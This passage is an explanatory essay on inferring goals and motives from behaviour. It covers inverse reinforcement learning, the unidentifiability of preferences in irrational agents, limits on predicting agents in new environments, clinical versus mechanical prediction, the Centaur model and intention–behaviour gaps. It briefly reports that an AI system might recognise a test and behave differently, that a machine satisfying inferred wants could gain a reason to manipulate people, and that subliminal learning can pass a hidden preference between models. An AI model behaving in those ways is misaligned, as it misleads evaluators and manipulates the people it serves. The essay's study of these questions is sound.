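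MacDermott's measure is most useful when we already have a goal in mind. When we don't, we can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse problem is to work out the reward function from observed behaviour. Engineers have used this method for tasks such as driving, where even an expert would struggle to describe what she is trying to achieve.

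The standard version assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem. A policy π (a rule that assigns an action to every state) is optimal for a reward function *R* if and only if, for every action *a*,

(P<sub>π</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> R ≥ 0

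The matrices P<sub>π</sub> and P<sub>a</sub> contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under the action, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent could never gain by doing *a* once and then returning to its policy.

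Many reward functions usually satisfy these inequalities. One that is zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This method selects a reward function but doesn't guarantee that it is the right one.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each changes none of the agent's choices. They call this representational unidentifiability and think we can ignore it. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. An agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square *x* may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, *y*, and pass through *y* when that adds no steps. We can't tell which from this maze, but we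 can move the walls. If *x* were at least eleven steps away and *y* at most four, the agent might go to *y*, and we would learn something about how it values the two.

If the experimenter can build any environment she likes, she can recover the reward function to any accuracy, apart from the harmless differences. The exception is an agent that is indifferent to everything, since its behaviour may be arbitrary. Amin and Singh's method has two stages:

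1. Pair off the states and give the agent a choice in each pair between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

The worst state is assigned a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a given state and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the worst state and a 70 per cent chance of the best, the given state is worth 0.7. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

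Real experimenters have less power than this, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With the best single maze they tried, the estimate for at least one square was wrong by more than 5. When they chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly generated mazes, it was about 0.97 at best. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) develops the idea of using several tasks to learn a reward function that carries over to new ones.

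These results are encouraging, but they assume that the agent does what is best for itself in every environment, even a newly built one, and that it always wants the same things. A mouse that needs time to learn a new maze would violate the first assumption. An AI system that can recognise a test might violate either assumption, or appear to.

### Three explanations of a tea-drinker

People make mistakes, and these often follow a pattern. Many researchers allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose well but sometimes slip at random. MacDermott and colleagues use the same formula for a clumsy mouse. It works badly for someone who makes the same mistake every time, because an algorithm based on it will infer that she wants whatever her mistake brings about.

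Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer if we don't know how rational someone is. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases and blunders. The observer knows the policy π and has to find a pair such that

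p(R) = π

There is one equation and there are two unknowns. Suppose that a woman always picks tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | Tea | Picks what she likes most |
| Anti-rational tea-hater | Anything but tea | Picks what she likes least |
| Creature of habit | Nothing in particular | Picks tea regardless |

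Watching her for longer would not tell us which explanation is right. If we charged her for the tea, a perfectly anti-rational tea-hater would still pay, since paying for something she hates is even worse than getting it free. If we asked whether she enjoys it, she would say she loves it if that was the answer most likely to bring her more. In general, if we reverse both everything a person wants and the way she chooses, her behaviour stays the same in every situation. A habit could fit too, but it would have to be a peculiar one, with an entry for every situation in which the tea-lover would do something different, much like the completed tables for tic-tac-toe.

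Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so their problem is worse than the one Amin and Singh solved. Watching the person in new mazes helps only when two explanations predict different behaviour somewhere, and these three explanations always predict the same behaviour.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the woman. If a helper brings her tea every morning, he pleases her if she loves tea, upsets her if she hates it, and wastes his time if she drinks it only from habit. Suppose that a cup of tea is worth 1 to her if she loves it and −1 if she hates it, that going without reverses those values, and that he tosses a coin to decide whether to bring one. In either case he is on average 1 point short of the ideal, while the worst policy would be 2 points short. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result: whatever the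 helper does, there is some reward function for which he falls short of the ideal by at least half as much as the worst policy would.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Scientists often choose between theories this way, and most people would say that the tea-hater is a silly hypothesis and the tea-lover a simpler one.

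They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which we can write as K. If we have a program for the planner and the reward, we need only a little more code to apply one to the other and get the behaviour. So the behaviour can't be much more complex than any explanation of it. But if we have a program for the behaviour, we also need only a little more code to write down the habit. We use the behaviour itself as the habit and set the reward to zero. Putting these together, for every pair that fits,

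K(habit) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(p, R) + a little more

No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the habit. The tea-hater explanation is about as simple as the tea-lover explanation, because a program that picks the lowest-scoring option is as short as one that picks the highest, and a minus sign is enough to reverse a list of rewards.

What counts as "a little" depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the correct explanation of human behaviour is a single character, but we would have to know the explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to reasonable languages, and admit that nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable. They also consider measures that penalise slow programs as well as long ones, and find that the bad explanations still do well.

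Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person is considerably more complex than the habit. It would have to specify the exact size of her biases and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, which people from different cultures disagree about. They present this as a conjecture and don't prove it. It seems plausible, but their case against simplicity doesn't really depend on it. If the sensible account were as short as the habit, we still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

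### What extra assumptions can do

People infer each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as choosing reasonably well. In the tea case, it would be enough to assume that adults usually get the drink they prefer when the choice is easy and familiar, and that most people have a preference. The first assumption rules out the tea-hater, and the second makes the habit unlikely.

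We could try to justify these assumptions from what we know about human beings. A creature that reliably sought out whatever it hated probably wouldn't have survived for long. But this argument works only if the creature's likes and dislikes were related to its survival, which is also an assumption about what creatures want. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of a similar suggestion, that we could explain away human biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced, because it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. We could also reason from our own case. I know that I drink tea because I like it, so she probably does too. That seems to me a good inference, but it also depends on more than her behaviour.

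The assumptions needn't be very strong. Researchers have successfully inferred both preferences and specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, by deciding in advance which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe work in which an algorithm first treats a person as noisily rational, then adjusts to the mistakes she makes. They hope that a few modest assumptions and a lot of data will be enough.

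The choice of assumptions has practical consequences when a machine does the inferring. Suppose an advertisement persuades our tea-drinker to switch to coffee. Her behaviour doesn't show whether the advertisement informed her, so that she now wants coffee, or manipulated her while she still wants tea. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that tries to satisfy people's inferred wants may have a reason to manipulate them, even if it assigns a low probability to the first kind of explanation. If it can make someone very easy to please, a small chance that she really wants this may be enough to make the attempt worthwhile by the machine's calculations.

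We might also look for the goal inside the agent. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are so good that he almost certainly can't beat them, but he is betting with great confidence. She can fold and give him the pot, or call and compare hands. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may have the opposite goal on this hand, because she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has inferred from his confidence that he will.

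If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called if it was above one half, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called if it was below one half. This would settle the question, provided the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was her estimate of that chance. With a human Alice, we would have to work out what the corresponding brain states meant. In practice we would just watch her play other hands, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but point out that we would be making a lot of normative assumptions.

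### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Both versions of Alice choose sensibly given what they believe. So even if we could assume that an agent was perfectly rational, we would still need to know its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how much this matters by taking the goal as given. They assume that:

- the agent acts as if it were guided by a causal model of the world;
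- the model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where we have observed the agent;
- the agent picks whatever it expects to yield the most utility;
- we can observe that utility.

These are generous assumptions, and they are enough to predict the agent exactly in the environment where we observed it. Bellot and colleagues ask what happens somewhere else. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I'll call A and B. We can picture five equally common types of patient. In the original environment, two of the types had a certain blood pressure and three did not. Doctors then want to use the system on patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. Here are the success rates according to two causal models that the AI might have:

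| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models agree on everything anyone has observed, so the agent chooses B in the original environment with either one. With the second drug, it chooses B if it has the first model and A if it has the second. The models differ because three of the five types never had that blood pressure before, so nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment at that level.

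Sometimes we can still rule a decision out. Let *z* be the value that the intervention imposes (here the blood pressure), and let *Y* be the utility, between 0 and 1. If we know nothing else about the patient, we can be sure that the agent won't choose A over B when

P<sub>B</sub>(z) E<sub>B</sub>[Y | z] − ( P<sub>A</sub>(z) E<sub>A</sub>[Y | z] + 1 − P<sub>A</sub>(z) ) > 0

The first term is the worst B could do, if it failed for everyone we haven't seen at that blood pressure. The part in brackets is the best A could do, if it succeeded for all of them. In the example, B worked for both types we have seen at that blood pressure and A worked for one, so the difference is 0.4 × 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = −0.4, and we can't rule A out. If 90 per cent of the original patients had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the difference would be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and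 we could rule A out. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. If it fails for every alternative, some model that fits the data would lead the agent to choose A, so no analysis of the same data could rule A out.

We can predict more if we have seen the agent in several environments that it understands well. But if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, we can't rule out any decision. The results also get weaker as we relax the assumptions. If the agent's beliefs about the original environment are somewhat wrong, the bound in the example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent is pursuing a proxy that is good at least 90 per cent of the time when the utility we observe is good, the bound is −0.64. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to what we observe, the bound is −1, the same as if we had never watched the agent. These bounds therefore depend on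 an inference about the agent's goal and can't replace it.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can show that an agent believes its own decisions are fair. They count a decision as fair to a patient if she would have done equally well had she belonged to a different group. They prove that we can learn almost nothing about this belief from behaviour in one environment. If patients in her group have an average utility of 0.6, for example, the agent may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed the result by anything from −0.6 to +0.4. The range always includes zero, so we can never show that the agent believes it is being unfair, and it is too wide to show that the agent believes it is close to being fair. We can learn somewhat more about the agent's beliefs about harm.

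Bellot and colleagues need to assume only that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model, not that it really has one, which sceptics may doubt of AI systems. *General agents contain world models* supports them against this doubt, since its proof doesn't start by assuming a world model.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score like MacDermott's measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They give several arguments of their own, some better than others, and don't rely on Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

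One problem is how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We could answer some of these questions by experiment, by swapping the cheese for a different kind or delaying the meal and seeing whether the mouse still runs. But we can always add another condition to a goal, and the simulated agent near the cliff shows that the best-fitting goal can be more specific than the intended one.

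Another argument concerns agents that respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one sees the other walk away from it, she has to decide whether he is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. His choice may depend on what he expects her to think. MacDermott's measure treats the rest of the world as a fixed background. Game theory could replace this assumption, but it becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. I think this is a good reason to doubt that the measure will work in realistic settings, but there could still be something objective to measure, since many objective quantities are too hard to compute.

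Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals from neural networks' weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify which task each had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, because different weights can perform the same task. They acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault, and one failed method is fairly weak evidence. It would be interesting to know whether running the networks on examples from both tasks would have been enough to tell them apart.

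Their most important argument is that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts the system's behaviour well in its own context. If so, a measurement may have no single correct answer.

Three explanations fit everything the tea-drinker would ever do, but this underdetermination isn't enough to establish the same conclusion. Alice's call fits two programs, though she may be running only one of them, and which one is a fact about her even if we never find out. The tea-lover and the tea-hater have opposite goals but get the same score on MacDermott's measure, so we can be unsure which goal an agent has and still agree on how goal-directed it is.

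The creature of habit is a harder case because she supposedly has no goal at all. If a goal is a structure inside the agent, the measure is wrong to give her a high score, but whether she has a goal is still an objective fact that a better measure could detect. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, and she behaves as the tea-lover does in every situation, then she has the same goal and the score is correct. Neither view implies that goal-directedness depends on the observer.

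To reach that conclusion, we would have to add that having a goal is only a matter of fitting an interpretation, and that no interpretation is better than all its rivals. Rajcic and Søgaard get something like this from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett accepted the first claim in a sense, but he insisted that the patterns in behaviour were objective, so his view doesn't commit anyone to Rajcic and Søgaard's.

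Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that the score depends on how we set up the model, though this alone doesn't make it subjective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it against the track or a passing car, but two people who agree on which to use will get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that physicists know how to convert one speed into the other, whereas nobody has a rule for converting a score for the goal of getting cheese into a score for the goal of not being hungry. I think that is right, so we should specify the goal when we ask how goal-directed a system is. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score similarly, as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about an agent's goals, and warn that a low score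 may only mean that we chose the wrong variables.

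## Predicting people without modelling their minds

An observer may predict someone's behaviour quite well without knowing what she wants. An insurer can price a policy from a driver's age and past accidents without asking why he drives as he does. Psychologists have studied for decades how well this kind of prediction works, and how much it improves when we also consider the person's goals.

### Formulas and experts

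*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone puts it into an equation or another fixed procedure. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies comparing the two and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

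Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the results of studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinical ones, but were substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The studies compared ways of combining information, and the information itself could be about motives. Grove and Meehl's examples include interviewers' ratings and people's descriptions of themselves. A clinician who has interviewed a patient and formed a view of what drives him does no better than an equation that contains no such view, but this doesn't necessarily count against trying to understand people.

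Suppose a probation service knows each offender's number of convictions and an interviewer's rating, from 0 to 10, of how much he wants to stay out of prison. A formula can give the rating the same weight for everyone. An officer with the same information may rely more on the rating for one man and more on the convictions for the next, without good reason. Kuncel (2013) reports that people seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it. If so, the service might do best to have a person rate the motive and use the formula to weight that rating. We could test whether the rating helps by removing it from the formula and seeing whether the predictions get worse.

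### A language model trained on human choices

Such formulas predict one outcome at a time. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues wanted a single model that could predict what people do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out in English. One transcript begins with instructions to choose repeatedly between two slot machines and win as many points as possible. It then lists the participant's choices and their results.

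Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further to predict the participants' responses. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They called the result Centaur and compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Each model's score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the participant's actual response, so lower scores are better.

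| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. Centaur's score means it gave a typical response a probability of e<sup>−0.44</sup>, or about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

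The other tests used experiments that were missing from the training data. The second used a task in which people fly spaceships to planets in search of treasure, but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. In the third, random guessing would score log 3, or about 1.10, and the specialised model did only slightly better. Centaur did much better, although it had trained on tasks with two options and on tasks with more than three, so three was within the range of its training. The logical reasoning test was the furthest from the training data, but Binz and colleagues had no specialised model to compare Centaur with, so the result shows only that the extra training helped. Centaur also captured people's behaviour in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

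These tests are weaker evidence about goals than they may seem. Centaur contains no explicit account of what anyone wants, but the transcripts can supply one, as the slot-machine instructions do. Participants given the new cover story or the third option were also still trying to win much the same kind of reward. A more revealing test would keep the slot machines but tell people to lose as many points as they can, so they would start avoiding the machine that gives the most points. If Centaur predicted this without having trained on any such experiment, it would have to be using the stated goal and not just the usual pattern of choices.

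Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought. On this view, Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The paper adds that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, including data that no human produced.

One of Binz and colleagues' results doesn't address the objection that the same method would work on other data too, though it might seem to. In an earlier study, participants had tried to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Binz and colleagues gave the same task to Centaur, which they had trained on human choices. It was right about the people 64 per cent of the time and about the artificial agent only 35 per cent, which matches the pattern among the original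 participants.

Their evidence from brain scans is more relevant. Although Centaur learned only from behaviour, its internal states predicted the brain activity of 94 people doing the treasure task better than Llama's did. For people reading sentences, the advantage was very small and not statistically significant at any single layer of the network. These correlations suggest that Centaur carries some of the same information as the brain, but it could still process that information quite differently.

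Someone who only wants to predict which button people will press can accept the whole objection and keep using Centaur. Binz and colleagues themselves say the next step is to turn the model into a theory of cognition.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur, a black box, to improve a simple explanation of people's choices. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. On a measure of fit for which lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these, people had sided with a more reliable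 expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts lowered the score to 71.7. The improved rule predicts as well as Centaur and is easy to understand, though the researchers used Centaur to find out what was wrong with the first version.

### Guessing where a figure is going

In everyday life we often predict people by guessing what they are after and working out how they would go about getting it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that we make the guess by running a model of planning in reverse. For a figure moving through a maze,

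P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right says how likely the figure would be to move as it did if it had that goal. It comes from a planner that usually takes the shortest route but sometimes errs. The second term says how likely the goal was before the figure moved.

In an example with invented numbers, a figure is equally likely to be heading for A or B, and a wall stands in the way. If the wall is solid, the figure has to go round it in either case, so we learn nothing about its goal when it does. Now suppose the wall has a gap that offers a short cut to B. A figure heading for A would still go round 80 per cent of the time, but one heading for B would do so only 10 per cent. If the figure goes round, the probability that it is heading for A rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent.

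We can then predict its next move by averaging over the goals. If a figure heading for A turns left at the end of the wall 90 per cent of the time, and one heading for B does so 10 per cent of the time, the probability of a left turn is 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 81 per cent.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In their first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a circle moving through a maze with three marked goals. The researchers told them that each circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the circle went around a wall instead of through its gap, participants rated the goal beyond the gap as less likely, as the formula predicts.

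Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. In one the figure kept a single goal, in another it could change goals, and in a third it could have a subgoal on the way. They also tried a crude rule that the goal is probably whatever the figure last moved towards. The version in which the figure could change goals fitted best. Because the crude rule often gives similar answers, they had included more complicated paths on which its answers would differ.

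This is good evidence about how observers infer goals, at least in simple mazes, but it doesn't show that the method predicts real people well. The participants knew that each circle had one of three possible goals. That gave them much of the information that, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone can't provide. The model also assumes that the circle knows the maze, whereas real people often act on false beliefs.

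Its main attraction is that a goal can carry over to a new maze. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inferred goals to predict how a figure would act in new situations or when its constraints changed. If someone fills in the gap in the wall, an observer who thinks the figure wants to reach B can work out its new route at once. Even infants seem to do something similar. In experiments the paper describes, babies under a year old expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal after the surroundings had changed.

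### What people intend and what they do

People, unlike circles, can tell us what they intend to do. In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) review studies in which people stated an intention, such as exercising five times a week, and researchers later recorded what they did. Across 465 studies, the average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.42. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure accounts for, so intentions accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites an older estimate of 0.53, or 28 per cent.

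Asking people what they intend to do helps an observer less when the observer already knows what they did before. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation between intentions and behaviour fell to 0.22, so intentions accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation that past behaviour left unexplained. Conner and Norman still class this as a medium to large effect by the field's usual standards.

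Some of the gap arises because people change their minds. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among the rest. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with another one. A woman may sincerely intend on Sunday to run on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes, she may want more to stay indoors. What she wants on Tuesday is then a better guide to her behaviour than what she intended on Sunday.

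None of these correlations shows that intentions cause behaviour. People who already exercise may say they intend to because they expect to carry on. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, and then compared the groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent.

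The change in intentions may not explain all of the change in behaviour. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 studies in which the treatment did not significantly change intentions. Behaviour in these studies still changed by 0.20 standard deviations, perhaps because the treatments also affected other things, such as people's confidence that they could carry out the behaviour. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects.

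Later reviews found a similar gap. Conner and Norman describe two of them. In a review of 25 experiments on diet and exercise, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41. In a review of 11 experiments on exercise alone, the figures were 0.45 and 0.15. Sheeran and Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (2016) that even when a variable predicts behaviour well in correlational studies, we can't infer from this how much changing the variable would change behaviour.

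These results are evidence against relying on what people say they will do. They are weaker evidence against modelling motives in general, because a questionnaire answer is itself behaviour and may be a poor sign of what someone wants.

### When the policy changes

The best general argument for modelling motives comes from economics. Governments used to assess policies with equations that economists had fitted to past data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such equations can't be trusted to compare policies, because people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. When a policy changes, people with the same goals as before may find a different way to reach them best, so an equation fitted to their behaviour under the old policy may not predict their behaviour under the new one.

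The usual example is inflation. In some periods, unemployment has been lower when inflation was higher, so a government might hope to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But if workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation, they will build it into wages and prices, and most of the fall in unemployment may disappear. Lucas's critics can reply that people sometimes adapt slowly, so an old equation may remain useful for a while, and that only evidence from the particular case can show how badly it fails.

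Suppose a woman drives to work and can park in a garage for £6 or illegally on the street, where the fine is £40. Wardens dislike the rain, so they check 25 per cent of cars on dry days but only 5 per cent on wet days. Her expected fine is therefore £10 on a dry day and £2 on a wet one. She wants to spend as little as possible, so she uses the garage when it is dry and the street when it rains. An observer who has recorded her parking and the weather for a year can predict where she will park from the weather almost perfectly.

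The council now installs cameras that check 25 per cent of cars every day. Under the observer's rule, she will still park on the street when it rains. But her expected fine on a wet day is now £10, so once she learns about the cameras she will use the garage. Her aim hasn't changed, so someone who knew it and the prices could have predicted the switch without any data from the new system. He could also have worked out that she would switch whenever the chance of a check rose above 6/40, or 15 per cent.

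He has to be right about her motive, though. She may never think about fines and may just like the walk from the garage to her office, except in the rain, when she would rather park by the door. This fits the same year of records, but it implies that the cameras will make no difference until she has had a few fines. If so, an observer who thought she was saving money would confidently make the wrong prediction, while one who merely extended the weather rule would be right. A single dry day with the wardens on strike would distinguish the two motives, because she would park on the street only if she was saving money.

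A successful prediction doesn't prove that we have found the right motive. In the discussion of sbenthall's claim about prediction, one commenter pointed out that drug companies usually choose a molecule because it acts on a particular protein, but a clinical trial can show that the drug works without showing that it works by acting on that protein. Another commenter answered that getting lucky with a wrong model is a poor reason to think we don't need a model.

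### Whether more data would be enough

A defender of black boxes can say that the parking observer simply had too little data. If she had records from many towns where the chance of a check varied, she would have seen drivers like this one switch at about 15 per cent, whatever the weather. That rule would survive the arrival of the cameras. It would fail if the council doubled the fine to £80, because the switch would then come at 7.5 per cent, but she could collect records from towns with different fines as well. In the end she would find that these drivers park on the street whenever

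chance of a check × fine < price of the garage

We would write down the same thing if we assumed that they wanted to save money. Like the second observer of Steve, she might now have a model of what people want without calling it one.

Centaur gives this reply some support. The specialised model had an explicit account of how people learn and choose, but it still did far worse than Centaur when the task had three options. A model of the mind can be as narrow as any statistical rule if its designers fitted it to one task. Centaur had the advantage of being trained on many tasks, including some with more options. The real disagreement between the two sides is about changes unlike anything in the data.

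Another commenter on sbenthall's post suggested judging a model by how large it has to be to predict correctly, rather than by whether it describes the agent's inner states. A model based on the parking driver's motive does well by that standard, because one short description covers every combination of price, fine and risk. A person with many conflicting aims and peculiar habits might need a description so long that a large statistical model would be no worse.

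A fair test would give a black box and a model of motives the same records, then change something that had never varied in those records, such as the size of the fine or what participants were trying to achieve. The researchers would write down the predictions before anyone saw the results. If the black box did as well as the model of motives across many such changes, we would have little reason to mention motives when predicting people. If it matched the model of motives only after being trained on people's responses to each new policy, motives would still be worth modelling wherever such data are hard or impossible to get. A central bank, for example, can't try twenty inflation policies on the same country the way a council can try cameras on one street.

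## When an action makes the motive behind it irrelevant

Sometimes we know what a person did and want to predict the results. If Alice gives $1,000 to a charity that hands out malaria nets, the charity can buy the same number of nets whether she cares about the people who will sleep under them or just wants to show off to her friends. We might conclude that actions in general screen off motives, so that once we know what someone did, knowing why she did it doesn't help us predict the results.

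*High-level actions don’t screen off intent*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this conclusion is mostly false. It accepts that the idea is more plausible for a donation to a distant cause than for most actions, and that it can usefully turn people's attention from themselves to the outside world.

### What a description leaves out

"Alice apologised politely" could describe many different actions. If she is sorry and hopes the other person is all right, her wording and expression will probably differ slightly from what they would be if she only wanted him to stop complaining. She doesn't consciously choose most of these details and may not notice them. She could think of both versions as the same polite apology, but he may well forgive her after one and not the other.

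Alice's motive helps us predict how the other person will react to her apology because we usually describe actions in a few words, which leave out detail. If we had a film of the apology with every pause and glance, knowing her motive might add little to our prediction, since he has to judge her mostly by what he sees and hears.

A commenter on *High-level actions don’t screen off intent* suggested asking how much information it takes to describe someone's influence. Betty can provide one more girl with a mentor by volunteering or by giving money to a mentoring programme. If she gives money, the amount is nearly all we need to know, and it makes no difference to the girl whether Betty gave it kindly or bitterly. Describing a choice among 1,024 possible amounts takes only 10 bits. If she volunteers, she makes hundreds of small choices of word, tone and timing every few minutes, and describing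 a hundred choices between two tones of voice could take 100 bits. Nobody could list all these choices in advance, so to predict how the mentoring will go, we would ask what Betty is like and how she gets on with children.

Researchers have found that a language model can acquire another model's liking for owls by training on number sequences that the other model generated, an effect called subliminal learning. We would describe the action of the model that generated the sequences as writing down numbers, and a person reading them would see nothing about owls.

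Motives can also matter because other people try to guess them. The bed-net charity may want to know why Alice gave so it can appeal to her and to similar donors. If it thinks she wants to help, it might send her honest reports of what went wrong. If it thinks she mainly wants to hear that she was right, it might send her flattering stories and perhaps start choosing projects that make good stories. Her $1,000 buys the same nets either way, but the charity's guess may change its work next year. Giving anonymously would largely prevent this.

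In cases like this, people respond to the motive they perceive. In a study described in Scientific American's *But I Didn't Mean It*, people felt more pain from equally strong electric shocks if they thought the shocks were deliberate. Someone who mistook an accident for an attack would presumably feel the extra pain too. So a perfectly faked apology could bring all the immediate benefits of a sincere one. The real motive affects how people respond only as far as they can detect it, and the apology example assumes that they often can.

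### Two donors who give the same amount

Even a complete description of an action may not be enough to predict what the person will do next. A commenter compared two versions of Alice, both of whom buy bed nets. One is obeying a court order, and the other is a committed effective altruist, a member of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Both click the same button today, but they may behave very differently once the court order ends.

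Suppose, with invented numbers, that we are equally likely to meet either Alice and that both are certain to give today. Later, when no order is in force, the one who cares gives again with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1. Our forecast after seeing today's gift is

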